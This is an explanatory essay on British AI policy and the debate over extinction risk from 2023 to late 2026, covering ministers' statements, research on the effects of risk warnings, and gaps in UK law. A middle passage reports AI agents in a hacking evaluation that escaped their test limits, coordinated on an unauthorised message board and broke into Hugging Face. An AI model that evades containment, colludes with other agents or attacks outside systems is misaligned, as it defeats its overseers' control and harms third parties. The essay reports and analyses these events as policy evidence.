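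Marc Warner made the most drastic suggestion. He ran Faculty AI, a London company that worked with OpenAI, and had signed the extinction statement. He also sat with Lawrence on the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government. In BBC News' *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*, he said there should at least be strong limits on the computing power that developers can use for artificial general intelligence. He said governments might at some point decide that "enough is enough" and ban algorithms above a certain size or level of complexity, because nobody could give a good scientific justification for why machines as clever as people, or cleverer, should be safe. He did not say where the limit should be, or how a government could enforce it on developers abroad. The idea has since gained supporters, and Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds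 of others signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*.

Warner wanted a ban only for the most general systems. He said narrow AI, such as systems that translate text or look for cancer in medical images, could be regulated like any existing technology. When people complained that focusing on extreme risks distracted from biased software, he compared choosing between the two to asking whether cars or aeroplanes should be safe, and said, "I want both." He also thought safety would help Britain compete, because an aeroplane is worth nothing unless its engines work.

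### "If you're only talking about"

Scully's warning, as worded, is almost impossible to dispute, because anyone who talks about *only* one thing will leave out the rest. People who talk only about protein mapping will likewise miss the dangers. It is a meaningful criticism only if a significant number of people were talking about nothing but extinction.

Few of the prominent signatories had overlooked AI's benefits. Demis Hassabis is the clearest example, because he signed the statement and also ran the company that made AlphaFold, the best-known example of the protein work Scully was praising. Six days after Scully spoke, Hassabis appeared with Sunak at London Tech Week. Davies reports in *Google's DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis calls for 'guardrails' in AI* that Hassabis told the audience AI offered "incredible opportunities" as well as risks. He recommended being optimistic about the opportunities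 but pursuing them with "exceptional care", because the effects could be huge either way and nobody knew enough about how to control the systems.

Other signatories spoke in similar terms. Warner (2023), in *Human Led Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture that November, predicted "many upsides" from AI in fields such as medicine and education before discussing the worries. Hendrycks had asked for action on present harms in the Center for AI Safety's press release. The center's newsletter the following week repeated the researcher Katja Grace's image of a crowd on thin ice, with silver and gold visible on the far shore. The treasure is real, but people who sprint for it may drown. Scully had a better case against the newspapers and broadcasters than against the signatories. The statement itself mentions no benefits, and someone who read only the headlines that week could easily have come away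 thinking only about extinction.

Scully may have been making a stronger claim, that frightened politicians would hold AI back, since to "miss out on" a benefit can mean to lose it as well as to overlook it. His examples do not support this very well. Protein mapping is a specialised use of AI, and neither Warner nor Bengio wanted to restrict such systems. Bengio thought them "much safer by nature" because they lack a broad understanding of people and the world. The pause letter would not have affected them either, since it concerned only models more powerful than GPT-4.

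Lesh's examples suit the argument better because several involved ChatGPT, a general-purpose system of the kind that licences, limits on computing power or a ban might delay. Bengio accepted that restricting access to such systems would slow both useful and dangerous work. He thought the delay was worthwhile until developers could show that the most powerful models were safe, while Lesh thought it would deprive people of better medicine and higher incomes.

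## The disputed claims and the evidence since 2023

### Extinction and other concerns

In 2023, many people complained that talk of extinction distracted the public from other matters, but nobody had tested whether it did. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, some read headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read headlines about AI's benefits. They then reported how worried they were.

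Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, they worried more about bias, misinformation and job losses than about the end of humanity. Hoes had little sympathy for the warnings, which she called "sci-fi doom" when she publicised the paper. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objects to that phrase but points out that any bias on her part would have worked against the result.

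This is good evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction make ordinary people forget about biased software. Scully's complaint, however, was that people would miss the good AI was doing. Participants read about benefits in the experiments, but the main findings concern how much they worried about harms, so they don't settle whether reading about extinction makes someone think less about benefits such as medical research. Reading a few headlines in an online survey is also much less exposure than people got from the coverage in early June 2023.

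The experiments also provide little evidence about institutions. A minister's time and a research budget are limited in a way that a person's capacity to worry may not be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this point. It accepts that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says that questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

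In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This might fit the argument of critics of the extinction statement, who had feared this sort of narrowing. But the government was mainly turning towards crime and national security, so talk of extinction is hard to blame for the change. Other regulators also kept their responsibility for discrimination, as the white paper had intended.

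Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that warnings of extinction don't hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings had failed to produce sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They found that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 complicates that conclusion. He left with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his post on X had 175 million views within weeks, according to Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, though it is unclear whether that attention will last.

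### The benefits Scully promised

Scully said that AI would only get better at mapping proteins for medical research. That was a good example, since Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and biologists now routinely use its predictions.

Predicting a protein's shape is only an early step towards making a medicine. One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs by mid-2025 was rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* on a 12-week trial with 71 patients in China. On average, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out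 about 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients, and many drugs that do well in small trials fail in large ones.

AI also speeds up only part of drug development. A computer can generate a candidate molecule in days, but patients still have to take it for months before anyone knows whether it works.

Scully was right, then, that the benefits were real and would grow. "Utopian" is too strong a word for them so far.

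### The break-in at Hugging Face

Scully's dystopia was vaguer than his utopia, because he gave no example apart from the film. The most useful test of it so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.)

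Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, summarised the incident in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She wrote that several agents had escaped the limits of their test by communicating on an unauthorised message board, and had then hacked the platform.

This is much closer to what Bengio described in 2023 than to *Terminator*. There is no sign that the agents hated anyone. While taking a test, they went beyond its limits and broke through another company's defences. The incident is also evidence against the reassurance that people ultimately set an AI system's goals, because OpenAI's staff set the task but didn't choose the message board or the attack.

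The July incident was a failure of containment, not a full loss of control. It showed that a leading company could fail to keep its agents inside a test, and that the agents could cooperate to get round the limits it had set. But OpenAI could still switch its systems off. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Agents that resisted an attempt to shut them down would be more alarming.

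This was a test of hacking ability, so it is less surprising that the agents hacked something than if they had been booking train tickets. However, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, mentions similar cyberattacks by American companies' agents on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

None of this is much evidence about extinction. To kill everyone, an AI system would need much greater abilities than it took to break into a software company, some reason to use them in a way that kills people, and a way past every defence that governments and companies put up. In Bengio's 2023 calculation, the incident should raise a reader's estimate of C, the chance that someone's instructions produce a dangerous autonomous system. It is weaker evidence about D, the chance that defences prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who thought extinction impossible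 because machines only do what people tell them should reconsider, but people who doubted it for other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing eight billion people, can reasonably keep those doubts.

In her House of Commons letter about the incident, Onwurah asked the minister what obligation companies had to report such incidents, how confident the government was in their safety tests, and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

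Ordinary crime may prove the more immediate danger. In November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced some of its services offline, and the prime minister said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Matt Clifford's warning about large cyberattacks, which he listed among near-term risks in his controversial interview the day before Scully spoke, has held up well.

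### Ministers after Scully

British ministers have changed their emphasis several times since June 2023, usually for reasons unrelated to Scully. Six days after his remarks, Sunak said at London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

On 26 October Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. The following week he hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre that Scully had mentioned in his June speech to the Commons. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

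Sunak also used the summit to announce the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, whose staff test new models for dangerous abilities. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he traced the institute to his May 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled. By the end of 2023 Sunak was talking about catastrophe much more seriously than Scully had, although he shared Scully's enthusiasm for the benefits and his reluctance to legislate.

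Labour won the general election of July 2024. In March 2025 one of its technology ministers, Feryal Clark, accused the Conservatives of dwelling on "doomsday scenarios". The charge was partly fair, because Sunak had built a summit around the most extreme risks. But the Conservatives had never stopped talking about growth, and Labour kept the institute that Sunak had founded. In a letter to Parliament that year, Clark's boss, the technology secretary Peter Kyle, cited an international report led by Bengio and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said that Britain must not ignore these risks.

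Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. He abolished DSIT, Scully's old department, and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). For a while Narayan sounded rather like Scully. In late September, when Ahmed asked him about Coxon's warning, he said people had to take such fears seriously when they came from inside the laboratories. He was concerned about models that went beyond their instructions, but thought the "logical loops" needed to make that an existential question were "quite significant and severe". He focused more on cyberattacks and also spoke about AI creating jobs.

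In early October Narayan complained that there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and recommended a middle ground between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). Scully had made much the same complaint about the *Terminator*, but before the Hugging Face incident rather than after it. Later that month, though, Narayan also warned against giving technology bosses a free hand (Hughes and Lloyd, *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, 2026).

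On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human direction. The day before, he had received a letter from the AI Security Institute. Self (2026), in *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’*, quotes the institute's leaders as saying that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

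Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Under these principles, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep it out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

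The warning was about control and did not predict extinction. Burnham was also careful to avoid the imbalance that Scully had complained about. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026), Burnham told the committee that he did not want "to create a sense that all is doom" and gave health research as an example of AI's potential. He credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset".

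Narayan's position shifted too. On 2 December, about two months after complaining of doomerism, he suggested that he was worried about the possibility of human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction from the technology*). The institute's letter is the obvious explanation for the change, though he may also have been following the prime minister.

Some commentators still preferred the older tone. The next day, the magazine spiked published Andrew Orlowski's column *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), with the summary that Burnham wanted to save the world from "a killer AI that doesn’t exist". No such AI exists, but Burnham was talking about systems that companies might soon build. The institute's own uncertainty is a better reason to be cautious about his warning.

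### British law in December 2026

The UK still has no binding law specifically for advanced AI. Companies must obey general laws on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, as Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains. This is essentially the arrangement the white paper described, though in September a government spokesperson warned against assuming it would "always be sufficient".

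Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised more, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes this pledge in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and argues that it rested heavily on abilities that were then hypothetical, but that AI systems have since acquired.

In the autumn, Narayan gave an unusual explanation for the lack of a bill. He said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the country lacked the necessary data centres and energy and because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed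 material may face a civil claim from the owners, but this is different from a ban. Copyright law also wouldn't stop a British company from using a dangerous model that someone had trained in California.

On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, published a much longer list of gaps in the law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten. Among other things, officials have no statutory power to get access to models, companies have no general duty to report AI incidents, and the state has no specific power to stop a dangerous system. The AI Security Institute therefore depends on companies' cooperation. The committee thought this would also limit AI's benefits, because people won't adopt AI widely if they don't trust it. Scully made a similar point in 2023, when he told the techUK conference that good regulations help to give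 confidence.

The government's reliance on cooperation also makes its closeness to the companies more awkward. In her September letter, Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Clifford had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds AI research.

Burnham's warning did not change the government's policy on legislation. Two days later, the government said it would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of the most advanced models. He argued that the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a British law would have little effect on them and might lead them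 to withhold their newest models from Britain, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) and Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

The second half of that argument is plausible for a market of Britain's size, but the first half is weaker because a country can set conditions for products used on its territory wherever the maker is based. The European Union has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though companies would find it much harder to leave a market that large.

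Reynolds's position is also in tension with another government proposal. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The two positions are compatible, because a power to test when ministers see a reason is weaker than a rule that every advanced model must pass a test. But the clause would go well beyond the white paper. At the end of November Burnham's office was still promising to pass the bill.
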